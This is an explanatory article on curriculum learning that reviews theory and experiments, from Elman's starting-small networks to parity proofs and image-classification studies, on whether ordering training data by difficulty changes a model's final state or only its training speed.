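# Curriculum learning: does ordering training data by difficulty change what a model learns, or only how fast?

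## What a training curriculum is, and what it could change

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on easier examples before harder ones. The idea comes from schooling, where children learn to count before they learn algebra, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named it in 2009. Developers usually shuffle the training data instead. Researchers still disagree about whether ordering the data changes the resulting model (its accuracy, its internal organisation, its behaviour on new cases) or only how long training takes.

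A curriculum may speed up learning, and may even give a network a more unified internal representation of its subject, but by the end the network will have trained on everything the evaluation tests. If so, ordering alone cannot produce selective competence, where a network is strong at chosen skills and lacks others. That would require a change in coverage, meaning which skills and cases the training data contains.

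### How training works

A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. For each training example, the network produces an output, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the right answer as a single number. The loss is high for a confident mistake and near zero for a confident correct answer. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is high when the model assigned low probability to the word that came next.

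Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and the training program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient, and ηₜ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes the weights as a position on a hilly surface whose height is the loss. Each step is short and goes downhill, so a run can end in a hollow that is not the lowest point.

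Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so practitioners use a batch, a small sample of examples. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Image classifiers are usually trained for many epochs. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained theirs for 35,200 steps, the equivalent of 100 epochs, in *When Do Curricula Work?*. Language models are often trained for about one epoch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pythia models, an open family built for research, were trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. That comes to 300 billion tokens, roughly the size of the dataset.

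Shuffling is the default because the gradient of a random batch points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of the whole dataset, and the noise evens out over many steps. If the data are sorted by difficulty instead, a long run of easy examples produces steps that suit only easy examples, and the network may lose what it has learned when it moves on to different material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shuffling also means the developer doesn't have to decide which examples are hard.

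Even when the training data is shuffled, a network learns some examples before others. For each image in a standard dataset of small photographs, Wu and colleagues recorded the epoch from which a network always classified it correctly. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, similar architectures learned the images in similar orders. This order is the implicit curriculum, and any deliberate ordering of the data is added to it.

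### Scoring, pacing and order

*On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) formalized a definition of a curriculum that Wu and colleagues adopted. It consists of three choices: a scoring function, an order and a pacing function. The scoring function gives each example a difficulty score, which may be a rule of thumb such as sentence length, or the confidence of another network that has already learned the task. The examples are then sorted in ascending order of difficulty for a curriculum, or descending order for an anti-curriculum. The pacing function sets how many examples from the sorted list are available at each step, and the program draws its batch at random from those.

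Suppose a network is to learn addition from six sums, and the scoring function counts the digits in the two numbers plus the carries.

| Sum | Digits | Carries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 21 + 34 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 + 34 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 68 + 57 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 486 + 357 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

One of Hacohen and Weinshall's pacing functions enlarges the pool by a constant factor at regular intervals. The pool's size at step i is g(i) = min(s × r^⌊i/L⌋, 1) × N, where N is the size of the dataset, s the fraction available at the start, r the growth factor and L the number of steps between increases. With s = 1/3, r = 2, L = 2, batches of two and steps counted from zero, steps 0 and 1 both use the two easiest sums, 2 + 3 and 7 + 5. Steps 2 and 3 draw from the four easiest, and steps 4 and 5 from all six. An anti-curriculum with the same pacing would start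 with the two hardest, 486 + 357 and 68 + 57.

The schedule has changed how often each sum is used, as well as the order. Over these six steps, the two easiest sums each come up 3.7 times on average, the middle two 1.7 times, and the hardest two 0.7 times. Shuffled training would have used every sum twice on average. Under this schedule, 486 + 357 has a 4 in 9 chance of never coming up.

### What else changes with the order

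If the ordered network in this example turned out better or worse at addition, we couldn't attribute the difference to the order, because several other things changed with it. Each of those needs its own control.

Coverage changes when a run stops before the hardest examples arrive, because the network has trained on a smaller and perhaps cleaner dataset. Training again on exactly the same examples in shuffled order controls for this. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes this test for three language-model curricula whose performance had peaked before the end of training. The shuffled subsets gave better results than shuffled training on the full data, so leaving out the hardest text had helped, but the ordered runs did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because the cut-off was chosen where they performed best.

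The easiest way to ensure that the ordered and shuffled runs use each example equally often is to make the curriculum a single sorted pass, in which every example appears once. If the curriculum needs several passes, the shuffled run can use each example as many times as the ordered run did, spread evenly over training.

The size of the available pool matters separately from its difficulty, because a network that starts on a small pool trains on the same few examples repeatedly. Hacohen and Weinshall included a random curriculum for this reason, as did Wu and colleagues. It keeps the pacing function but assigns the difficulty scores at random, so the pool grows on schedule without getting harder. If the random curriculum does as well as the easy-first one, sorting by difficulty did not help.

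The learning rate is the confound that experimenters most easily miss. In the update rule above, it scales the effect of whichever examples arrive at that moment, and most training runs lower it as they go. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, set the usual peak at 0.003 and the final value at 0.00001, so a gradient of the same size moved the weights 300 times less at the end than at the peak. They sorted web text from low to high quality rather than from easy to hard, but the same problem applies to both orders. The sorted order clearly beat shuffling under a constant learning rate, but much of that advantage disappeared under standard decay.

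The learning-rate schedule can even change which data order works better. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), models that had already trained on web text received a fixed amount of mathematical text, either all at the end or earlier and mixed with more web text. With a learning rate that fell throughout this stage, the early mixture gave the lower final loss on mathematics. With a constant rate, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lower loss. Researchers who tested only one schedule could have attributed either result to data order alone.

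A fair comparison requires at least tuning the learning rate separately for each condition, as Hacohen and Weinshall did. They point out that starting with a small pool of examples has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, and that this may explain some of the gains in an earlier study by Weinshall's group, which lacked such tuning. The timing of data matters even without sorting. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that a finished model retains data from some points in training better than data from others, even when every batch is drawn at random.

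Sorting training data by difficulty can also sort it by subject. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges that its measures of linguistic difficulty also reordered the text by source, and that its experiments cannot separate the two effects. Hacohen and Weinshall avoided the equivalent problem with images by keeping the classes balanced in the pool at every stage. Sorting by difficulty within each source would avoid the problem for text.

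### Four possible effects

With all of this held equal, order could still make four kinds of difference.

A curriculum could let a model reach the same accuracy in fewer steps, in which case a model trained on shuffled data catches up later. It could also raise final accuracy, in which case the gap remains however long both runs continue. Experiments that stop every run after a fixed number of steps often fail to separate these two effects, because a model that only learns faster is also ahead when training stops early.

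A curriculum could also change a network's internals without changing its accuracy. A network trained to add might have a unified representation of carrying, with one encoding shared by every column, or a fragmented one, with separate encodings for the units, tens and hundreds. A network's whole world model, its internal representation of how the things it trained on relate to one another, could also be unified or fragmented. Two networks that differ in this way can have identical scores, so researchers have to examine their internals to tell them apart.

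The remaining possibility is that models reach equal test accuracy but behave differently on new cases. Elman gives a small example. A network learns to put 101101, 000000 and 001100 in class 1, and 010110, 111011 and 000111 in class 0. At least three rules fit all six patterns. Class 1 might hold the patterns that are symmetrical about the middle, have an even number of ones, or have a zero in fifth place. A new pattern, 011101, belongs in class 0 under the symmetry rule and in class 1 under the other two. If a test contained only patterns on which the rules agree, three networks that had each learned a different rule would all get full marks.

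### Path dependence

Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the route training took, given the same data. If it is high, two runs over the same examples in different orders should produce different models, even if their accuracy is the same. Structures that form early should also survive, so inspecting the network halfway through training should be a good guide to its final state. If path dependence is low, later training replaces whatever the early stages built, different orders produce much the same model, and a curriculum can do little except save time. Path dependence may vary between networks and tasks.

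Elman describes a case in which the order of the training data changes what a network learns. Exclusive-or is a function of two bits that gives 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. If the trainer withholds the case 1, 1 until late, the network typically learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot adjust when the fourth arrives. Elman attributes this to the network's units, whose response curve flattens as the weights grow. Each weight change is proportional to the slope of that curve, so even a large error produces only a small correction. Many current networks use units that do not flatten in this way, so this mechanism may not fully apply to them.

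Evidence from ordinary shuffled training is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, each with different starting weights and batches. Apart from two outliers, accuracy was consistent across runs of the same size, and the linguistic information inside the networks developed in much the same way. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement probably comes from small models guessing on questions that are too hard for them, and because starting weights and data changed together, the score does not show the effect of order alone. It still provides a baseline, since a curriculum has changed a model's behaviour only if the resulting model differs from a shuffled run by more than two shuffled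 runs differ from each other.

### Starting small

The modern debate goes back to Elman's main experiment. A small recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as it reads, had to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar with relative clauses. When it trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. Elman then divided training into five phases, each with five passes over 10,000 sentences. The share of simple sentences fell from 100% in the first phase to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally zero. With this ordering, the network learned the grammar and handled new sentences. It also succeeded on the full language when Elman cleared its memory after every three or four words at first, then lengthened the interval with each phase.

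Elman argued that simple sentences let the network form basic categories, such as noun and verb or singular and plural, before long sentences could obscure them. Plots of the networks' internal activity fitted this explanation, since the successful network clearly separated number and clause depth, while the failed one was noisier. But the failed network was also less accurate, so the plots do not show that training order changes internal representations when accuracy is equal.

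Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit and could not. They trained 240 networks on six versions of a similar grammar, half of them on the full language throughout and half in stages. Staged training did not do better on any of the six versions, and it did worse overall. They found an advantage for it only in an artificial case, where every sentence was complex and its clauses were unrelated to one another. With settings close to Elman's, starting on the full language still worked better, though both kinds of network did far worse than under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Their longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), also found no need to start small. Elman had repeated both the failure and the success under a variety of settings, so the disagreement was never fully resolved.

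Rohde and Plaut's comparison was also unbalanced. All their networks made 26 passes over 10,000 sentences, but the staged networks trained on about 120,000 complex sentences, counting repeats, and the others on 195,000. Rohde and Plaut gave the staged networks six more passes over the final, hardest mixture than Elman's design did, so that their performance could level off. This makes it less likely that the staged networks did worse because they had too little practice.

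## Theory: when the order of examples can alter the final model

For some small networks, mathematicians can describe exactly how training proceeds or prove how many steps it must take. Their results show when the order of examples doesn't affect the final model, and identify a few cases where it does.

### When order cannot matter

A model with a single weight, w, is trained on two examples. The loss on example A is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The loss on example B is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Their sum is lowest at w = 2. This sum is a simple convex function, and its graph is a bowl with no other low points. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent on the sum reaches w = 2 from any starting point.

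Suppose a schedule starts with A and adds B later. The first stage moves w to 1 and the second moves it to 2. If the schedule starts with B instead, w goes to 3 and then back to 2. Any schedule that ends with enough training on both examples settles at 2. Shuffled training does too, apart from jitter from batch to batch.

If the schedule replaces A with B, w settles at 3, the same value it would reach without any training on A. On a problem like this, the first stage does not affect the final model if later training converges, meaning that it runs until further steps change nothing.

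To keep some of what the first stage learned, the trainer can add a penalty for moving away from that stage's solution, w = 1. With a penalty of strength g, the second stage minimises (w − 3)² + g(w − 1)². Setting the slope to zero gives 2(w − 3) + 2g(w − 1) = 0, so w = (3 + g)/(1 + g). When g = 0, w is 3, and increasing g moves w towards 1. The final weight now depends on which example came first.

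| Final stage | Final w, starting with A | Final w, starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 2 | 2 |
| The other example alone | 3 | 1 |
| The other example alone, with a band of strength 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Order also matters if training stops early. If training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and takes one step on each example, w moves to 0.2 and then 0.76 with A first, or to 0.6 and then 0.68 with B first. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives a general formula for the gap between the A-first and B-first results, which is approximately the learning rate squared × (curvature of B's loss × slope of A's loss − curvature of A's loss × slope of B's loss). Here both curvatures are 2 and the slopes at the start are −2 for A and −6 for B, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−4 + 12) = 0.08, which exactly matches the actual gap.

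The gap between the two runs soon closes if training continues on both examples together. Each step on the examples' average loss moves w a fifth of the way to 2, so the gap also shrinks by a fifth. It is below 0.01 after ten steps and below 0.001 after twenty.

Sweeney used the same formula to predict which order of two text sources would give a language model the lower loss on a third. In instruction tuning, where a model learns to follow requests, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each source and 73.1% after twenty. Guessing would score 50%. Some decline is natural because the formula describes only the first few steps. Another possible reason, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, is that after longer training the better order may itself change from one run to the next.

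Chen and colleagues also extend the convex argument to linear models with many weights. They name three conditions under which the order of two skills should stop mattering: training at each stage runs to convergence, the two sets of data never contradict each other, and the model has enough capacity for both. Any remaining effect of order comes from test cases that the training data leave undetermined, and it shrinks as the data cover more of them. The one-weight example violates the second condition, since A and B require different values of w. If B's loss were 5(w − 1)² instead, every order would end at w = 1.

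When training stops short of convergence, Chen and colleagues' equations contain two competing terms. One grows in proportion to the number of steps, regardless of which skill came first. The other depends on that order and grows with the square of the number of steps. The difference between staged and mixed training can therefore change sign as training goes on, as it did in 72% of the random pairs they simulated. Two experiments with the same data could reach opposite conclusions because they stopped at different times. The theory predicts only the direction of such effects, and their measurements show that full fine-tuning of a language model departs from the linear behaviour the theory assumes.

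### Easy examples that show what to ignore

In the one-weight model, neither example is easier than the other. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) analyses a small network for which difficulty has a precise meaning. A "teacher" network with fixed weights labels each input +1 or −1, according to the sign of a weighted sum. A "student" network of the same shape has to recover the teacher's weights from labelled examples. Half of the teacher's weights are zero, so half of the numbers in each input don't affect the label, and nothing in the data marks which half. In the easy examples, the irrelevant numbers are all zero. In the hard ones, they vary as much as the relevant numbers do.

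Rearranged slightly, their formula for the student's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(c / √(1 + Δr))

Here c measures how closely the student's relevant weights align with the teacher's, with 1 for a perfect match. Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs, which is 0 for easy examples and 1 for hard ones, and r is the squared size of the student's irrelevant weights relative to its relevant ones. A student with c = 0.9 and r = 1 gets 86% of easy examples right but only 72% of hard ones. If its irrelevant weights shrank to zero, it would get 86% of both. So to do well on hard examples, the student has to align its relevant weights with the teacher's and eliminate its irrelevant ones.

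Saglietti and colleagues first trained the student on each example only once. They tuned the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and the weight decay (which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero) separately for each order. The curriculum performed best, followed by shuffled training and then the anti-curriculum. The curriculum mainly sped up learning and had little effect on the student's final accuracy.

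The ranking also depended on the settings. The curriculum and the anti-curriculum both beat shuffled training in part of the range that Saglietti and colleagues explored, and the anti-curriculum did best when there were few examples in total and very few easy ones. They suggest that when hard examples are too noisy to teach much, the student may make better use of clean ones that come at the end. The anti-curriculum also did best when the student's starting weights were too large. These reversals may help explain why experimenters have recommended opposite orders.

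Ordering did not help when every input was relevant. Saglietti and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer in which people learned to classify pictures by a single feature. Starting with easy pictures helped a great deal when three-quarters of the features were irrelevant, and made no difference when none were.

In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) computed the best of all possible schedules for almost the same model, with equal numbers of easy and hard examples and a fixed amount of training. At a constant learning rate without weight decay, the best schedule was easy, then hard, then easy again. Starting with hard examples gave better alignment with the teacher, starting with easy ones kept the irrelevant weights smaller, and the three-part schedule balanced the two. With strong weight decay, which shrinks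 the irrelevant weights anyway, hard-to-easy order was best. When they optimised the learning rate together with the order, easy-to-hard became best in every setting they tried, with the learning rate dropping sharply at the switch to hard examples.

Many networks train on the same examples repeatedly. Saglietti and colleagues modelled this by training the student to convergence on one part of the dataset and then on the other, using a convex loss. As in the one-weight example, the final weights depended only on the second part, so the curriculum had no lasting effect.

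They then added an elastic penalty, (γ/2)‖W₂ − W₁‖², where W₁ is the student's weights at the end of the first stage, W₂ is its weights during the second, and γ sets the penalty's strength. With γ tuned, staged training reached clearly higher final accuracy than training on everything at once when only a small share of the inputs was relevant. The gain was largest when the share of easy examples was close to the share of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data could do harm.

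Order alone does not explain the restored gain, because the penalty changes the loss. With the penalty, the anti-curriculum also beat single-stage training, though by less than the curriculum did. Some of the benefit therefore came from training on clean and noisy data separately, in either order, and retaining what the network learned in the first stage. Saglietti and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They placed two photographs side by side and trained a single-layer network to classify the left one, making the task harder by raising the contrast of the right one. A curriculum with the elastic penalty improved accuracy on the hard pairs, particularly when easy pairs made up much of the data.

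### Networks that can settle in different places

Networks with hidden layers generally have loss surfaces with many minima, so early training can affect where they finish. Sarao Mannelli, Ivashinka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, studied this with a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem whose inputs include many irrelevant dimensions. The data form four clusters. Two at opposite ends of a line belong to one class, and two at opposite ends of a perpendicular line belong to the other. A two-layer network needs at least four hidden units to solve this, one for each cluster. If two units start nearest to the same cluster, another cluster may have no unit, and in the version without noise the network cannot recover.

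Their curriculum first exaggerated the difference between the clusters by placing the centres three times as far out as normal, then moved them back over the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps. Each step used a new example. One comparison network received the same mixture of exaggerated and normal examples in random order, and another received only normal ones.

At moderate noise, the ordered network covered more clusters and reached a lower final loss than the other two. At very low noise, it covered slightly fewer. Some noise early in training can push a badly placed unit towards an uncovered cluster, and the exaggerated examples reduced that noise. At very high noise, none of the networks did much better than chance.

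To separate speed from final performance, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained the networks for much longer while keeping the number of exaggerated examples at 1,000, so that in the longest runs they made up only 0.1% of the data. Every network then had time to get close to the bottom of whichever hollow it had reached, so a faster start mattered little. The ordered network kept an advantage, while the randomly ordered one did no better than the network that never saw an exaggerated example. In this small network, order changed the final model even though the ordered and shuffled runs used the same mix of examples.

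The advantage disappeared as the network grew, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each hidden unit settles at random on one of the four clusters. Four units would cover all four clusters only 9% of the time, ten units 78%, and twenty units 99%. A large network will probably have a suitable unit near every cluster from the start, which leaves little for a curriculum to improve.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, they used 5,000 clean images as easy examples and 5,000 with added noise as hard ones. The benefit of the curriculum grew until the network's layers were 100 units wide, then shrank as they widened further. Adding layers also reduced the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the ordered networks finished training at a reduced learning rate on only noisy images, the kind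 used in the test, while the shuffled networks trained on the whole mixture throughout. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 photographs with distracting frames around them, the gap between ordered and shuffled networks also narrowed as the networks grew.

They conjecture that large networks lose the benefit of curricula more generally, because extra units make the loss surface smoother and closer to convex. But they acknowledge that curricula help some very large language and reinforcement-learning models, and suggest that even those models may be small relative to the difficulty of their tasks. If so, the number of weights alone does not determine whether order matters.

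### Learning parity from hard examples

In these models, a network can still learn something from hard examples alone, but for some other functions, hard examples give gradient descent almost no signal at the start of training. The standard case is parity. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which k. If those bits are −1, +1 and −1, the label is +1.

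Flipping any relevant bit reverses the label, so when the bits are random, a learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits still can't do better than guessing. Gradient descent starts by strengthening inputs that correlate with the label. If each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single bit correlates with the label, so the first gradients barely indicate which weights to increase.

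Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied data in which some strings of bits are easier than others. In the easier strings, which they call sparse, most bits are +1, so each bit has a positive average, m. In the rest, which they call dense, +1 and −1 are equally common.

To find a bit's correlation with the label, multiply the two together and take the average. A relevant bit already appears in the label, and since (−1)² and 1² are both 1, it cancels out. That leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, whose average is mᵏ⁻¹. An irrelevant bit adds a factor, giving a product of k + 1 bits with an average of mᵏ⁺¹. Relevant bits therefore stand out from irrelevant ones by

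mᵏ⁻¹ − mᵏ⁺¹

With k = 6 and m = 0.5 (three-quarters of the bits are +1), the gap is 0.03125 − 0.00781, or about 0.023. In dense strings m is zero, so the gap is too. If sparse strings make up 1% of a shuffled dataset, the gap over the whole dataset falls to about 0.00023.

The smaller gap takes far more examples to detect. The random error in an average of n values of +1 or −1 is about 1/√n, so it shrinks to 0.023 at around 1,800 examples and to 0.00023 at around 18 million. Collecting 1,800 sparse strings requires looking through about 180,000 strings from the mixture, which is still a hundred times fewer than 18 million. Sorting the strings only requires counting the −1s in each one, so it can be done without knowing which bits are relevant.

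The curriculum that Abbe and colleagues analyse trains the network's first layer only on sparse strings. The weights on the relevant bits grow while the others stay close to zero. The second layer then trains on the full dataset, which is a convex problem because the relevant bits already stand out.

They prove that a two-layer network trained in this way learns any parity on a fixed number of bits, k, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the string length, d. They also prove that if k is at least 6 and sparse strings are rarer than about 1 in d³⁺ᵟ, for some positive δ, a fully connected network of similar size trained on shuffled data needs at least about d¹⁺ᵟ steps to do noticeably better than guessing. For strings of 100 bits and δ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ordered network needs about 100 steps and the shuffled one at least 10,000.

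The assumptions are far from ordinary practice. With those same numbers, only one string in 100 million is sparse, and the lower bound requires batches of about 10¹⁶ examples. The upper bound relies on training one layer at a time with an unusual loss function. The lower bound applies to noisy gradient descent, which caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it. Abbe and colleagues expect ordinary gradient descent to do no better, but no one knows how to prove it. The lower bound is also only on the number of steps, so the shuffled network might still catch up with more training.

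Their experiments used a more conventional network, with four hidden layers that all trained at once. It had to learn the parity of 5 bits out of 100, and the sparse strings contained one −1 on average. When every batch was new, the shuffled network needed more steps as sparse strings became rarer, while the number of steps the ordered network needed did not depend on their rarity. When half of the strings were sparse, ordering made learning slower.

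Abbe and colleagues also trained networks on fixed datasets of between 10,000 and a million strings until each network fitted its training data. On some datasets, the ordered network then classified new strings almost perfectly, while the shuffled one did not. The difference was greatest when 1% of the strings were sparse. Since both networks had finished training, the final models differed, not only the speed of training. However, the ordered network also trained more on sparse strings, so the comparison does not separate the effect of order from that of repetition. With a million strings, shuffled training succeeded even when none of them were sparse.

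The benefit was also limited when the target was more complicated. For a sum of a 5-bit parity and a separate 6-bit parity, the curriculum helped the network learn only the 5-bit part. It hardly helped when the target combined a 2-bit parity with a 6-bit one that included the same two bits. Abbe and colleagues conclude that their method mostly helps with the simplest term, and suggest that further stages might help with the rest.

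Labels can also provide the easier material. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) examines distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs. Learning a parity from dense strings takes at least about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, even if the student copies a fully trained teacher. If the student first copies a partly trained teacher and then the finished one, it needs only about 2ᵏd²/ε² examples, where ε is the target loss. For d = 100 bits, k = 6 relevant bits and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 64 million examples instead of 10 billion. The partly trained teacher's outputs help because they contain some information about individual relevant bits, although the strings themselves are no easier.

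### Needing easy examples, or needing them first

A network may need easy examples in its training data without needing to see them first. Comparing a curriculum with training on hard examples alone can't show whether the order matters or only the presence of easy examples, so researchers also have to compare it with shuffled training on the same examples.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove results for both situations in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task requires a chain of lookups, some in the input and some in the network's memory. For example, suppose a prompt states that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model must already have learned that quarterbacks play football. In the formal task, the input contains k rearrangements of N items, and the network has to learn another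 k that stay the same for every input. The network starts from one item, applies a learned rearrangement and then one from the input, and repeats this k times. Wang and colleagues call this k-fold composition.

The first result concerns training on k-fold examples alone. It covers any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, which is a common way to model gradient descent. For these methods, either the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow like N raised to a power proportional to k. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the answer, but learning is hard because a partial solution gives no measurable improvement, much as finding some of the relevant bits does not help with parity.

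Adding easier examples removes the exponential requirement. Wang and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on compositions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. It learns the whole task from a number of examples proportional to about k⁴N⁶. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it squares the exponential requirement.

The guarantee requires the same order of magnitude of data whether the examples arrive in stages or all mixed together. Mixing works because each layer depends on the one below, joining two of its chains into one twice as long. Until the lower layer has learned its part, it spreads its attention evenly over the input, and the gradient for the layer above is practically zero. The layers therefore learn one after another even when the data are shuffled, and this implicit curriculum makes a deliberate one unnecessary here.

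The proofs simplify training considerably. Wang and colleagues fix some of the weights in advance, take one very large step per layer, and give the network a separate output for each length of chain. They also trained a standard transformer on 4-fold composition with an ordinary method. It learned the task from 100,000 mixed examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on length 4.

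Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. Their simplified transformer receives two chains of points and has to name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can write out intermediate steps, but the reward depends only on the final answer. If enough of the training problems are easy ones that start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one at a time, which also works for longer chains. Without easy problems, even exponentially long training leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. The easy problems can be anywhere in the shuffled data.

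These results suggest that the training data needs to include easy examples. Removing them may also prevent the model from learning a harder skill that builds on them. Eric Michaud and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments on compositional parities. Putting the easy examples back in any order may be enough for the model to learn the harder skill.

Mixing easy examples in at random seems to be enough only in some cases, depending partly on how common they are. In Wang and colleagues' mixture, every chain length has equal weight, so the longer chains do not obscure the signal from the shorter ones. In the parity data, sparse strings are rare, and the network trained on shuffled data did badly until their share increased. The exaggerated examples in Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' longest runs were rarer still, at 0.1%, and did not help when the order was random. In cases like these,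 a developer might get much of the benefit of a curriculum by raising the share of easy examples and continuing to shuffle.

Some evidence suggests that training on a mixture can fail for other reasons. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports experiments in which transformers had to learn several rules for continuing number sequences. With two rules and a random tenth of the input masked, models trained on both rules together had not learned to generalise to both after 1,200 epochs. Models trained with a curriculum that added the rules one at a time did. Their accuracy on the first rule fell when the second was added, then recovered as training continued. In a broader test, a two-layer model learned five rules with the curriculum, and a four-layer model learned ten. Joint training may only be slower, though, and might have succeeded with more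 epochs.

*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tests order more directly, by comparing each schedule with a constant mixture that has the same total exposure to each difficulty level. Moving gradually from easy to hard improved performance on the hardest levels, while moving from hard to easy often made it worse. But the runs had a fixed training budget, and the paper attributes the gains mainly to more efficient use of it, so the easy-to-hard schedule may also have only sped up learning.

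## Image classification: orderings compared under equal conditions

In theory, the order of the training data could affect an image classifier's final state. Training one takes so little compute that researchers can do it thousands of times and compare orderings thoroughly. Early experiments favoured curricula. In a much larger later experiment, curricula made no difference to final accuracy unless training was very short or many of the labels were wrong.

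### Simple shapes first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues proposed in *Curriculum Learning* (2009) that a curriculum works as a continuation method, a general technique for finding low points on a hilly surface. The technique starts with a heavily smoothed version of the surface, with only the broad valleys. Once the optimiser reaches the bottom of a valley, the technique gradually restores the detail, and the optimiser follows the low point as it shifts. The optimiser may end up at a lower point than it would have found by starting on the detailed surface, but this isn't guaranteed.

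In a curriculum, easy examples take the place of the smoothed surface. In Bengio and colleagues' formal definition, each example has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its normal chance of being drawn. A schedule is a curriculum if no weight falls, every weight ends at 1, and the entropy of the draws (a measure of their variety) keeps rising. For instance, if the program draws equally from two images, then four, then eight, the entropy rises from one bit to two to three.

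Difficulty is not part of these conditions, so a pool of images satisfies them even if it grows in random order or from hardest to easiest. Bengio and colleagues defined "easy" separately for each experiment.

In Bengio and colleagues' best-known experiment, a network with three hidden layers had to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles in grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. The easy training set had 10,000 images of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The target set had 10,000 images in which the shapes could have any proportions. The network trained on the easy set up to a chosen epoch, then on the target set until it reached 256 epochs or its error on separate validation images stopped improving. They tried eight switching points, from epoch 0 (no curriculum) to epoch 128, with 20 random starts for each.

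The latest switch, at epoch 128, gave the lowest error on new images of the target kind. Bengio and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and network size that worked best without a curriculum, so the tuning did not favour it. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results.

The ordered networks had trained on twice as many different images as the baseline, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a network that switched at epoch 16. This suggests that the extra images don't fully explain the best curriculum's advantage. But the mixed-set network was still training on squares and circles at the end, while the ordered network spent its last epochs entirely on the kind of shapes in the test. That difference could account for some of the gap.

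### Difficulty scored by a trained network

Ten years later, Hacohen and Weinshall used trained networks to decide which photographs were easy, since photographs have no obvious equivalent of squares and circles. They passed each training image through Inception, a large classifier already trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and took the 2,048 numbers produced by its next-to-last layer. They trained a simpler classifier on those numbers and used its confidence in each image's correct label to score the image's difficulty.

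Inception's scores bring in information from outside the dataset, which might itself explain a benefit. Hacohen and Weinshall therefore also tried a self-taught version. The network trained on shuffled data, scored the images by its own confidence, then retrained from scratch with the images ordered by those scores. This gave a similar benefit but required an extra training run. Scoring images by the network's current loss during training lowered accuracy.

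Their main test used only five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The five classes were all kinds of small mammal, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. They trained a moderate-sized network 50 times in each condition. With the easy images first, the network learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than with shuffled data. The random curriculum did about as well as shuffling, so the growing pool did not explain the gain in this case.

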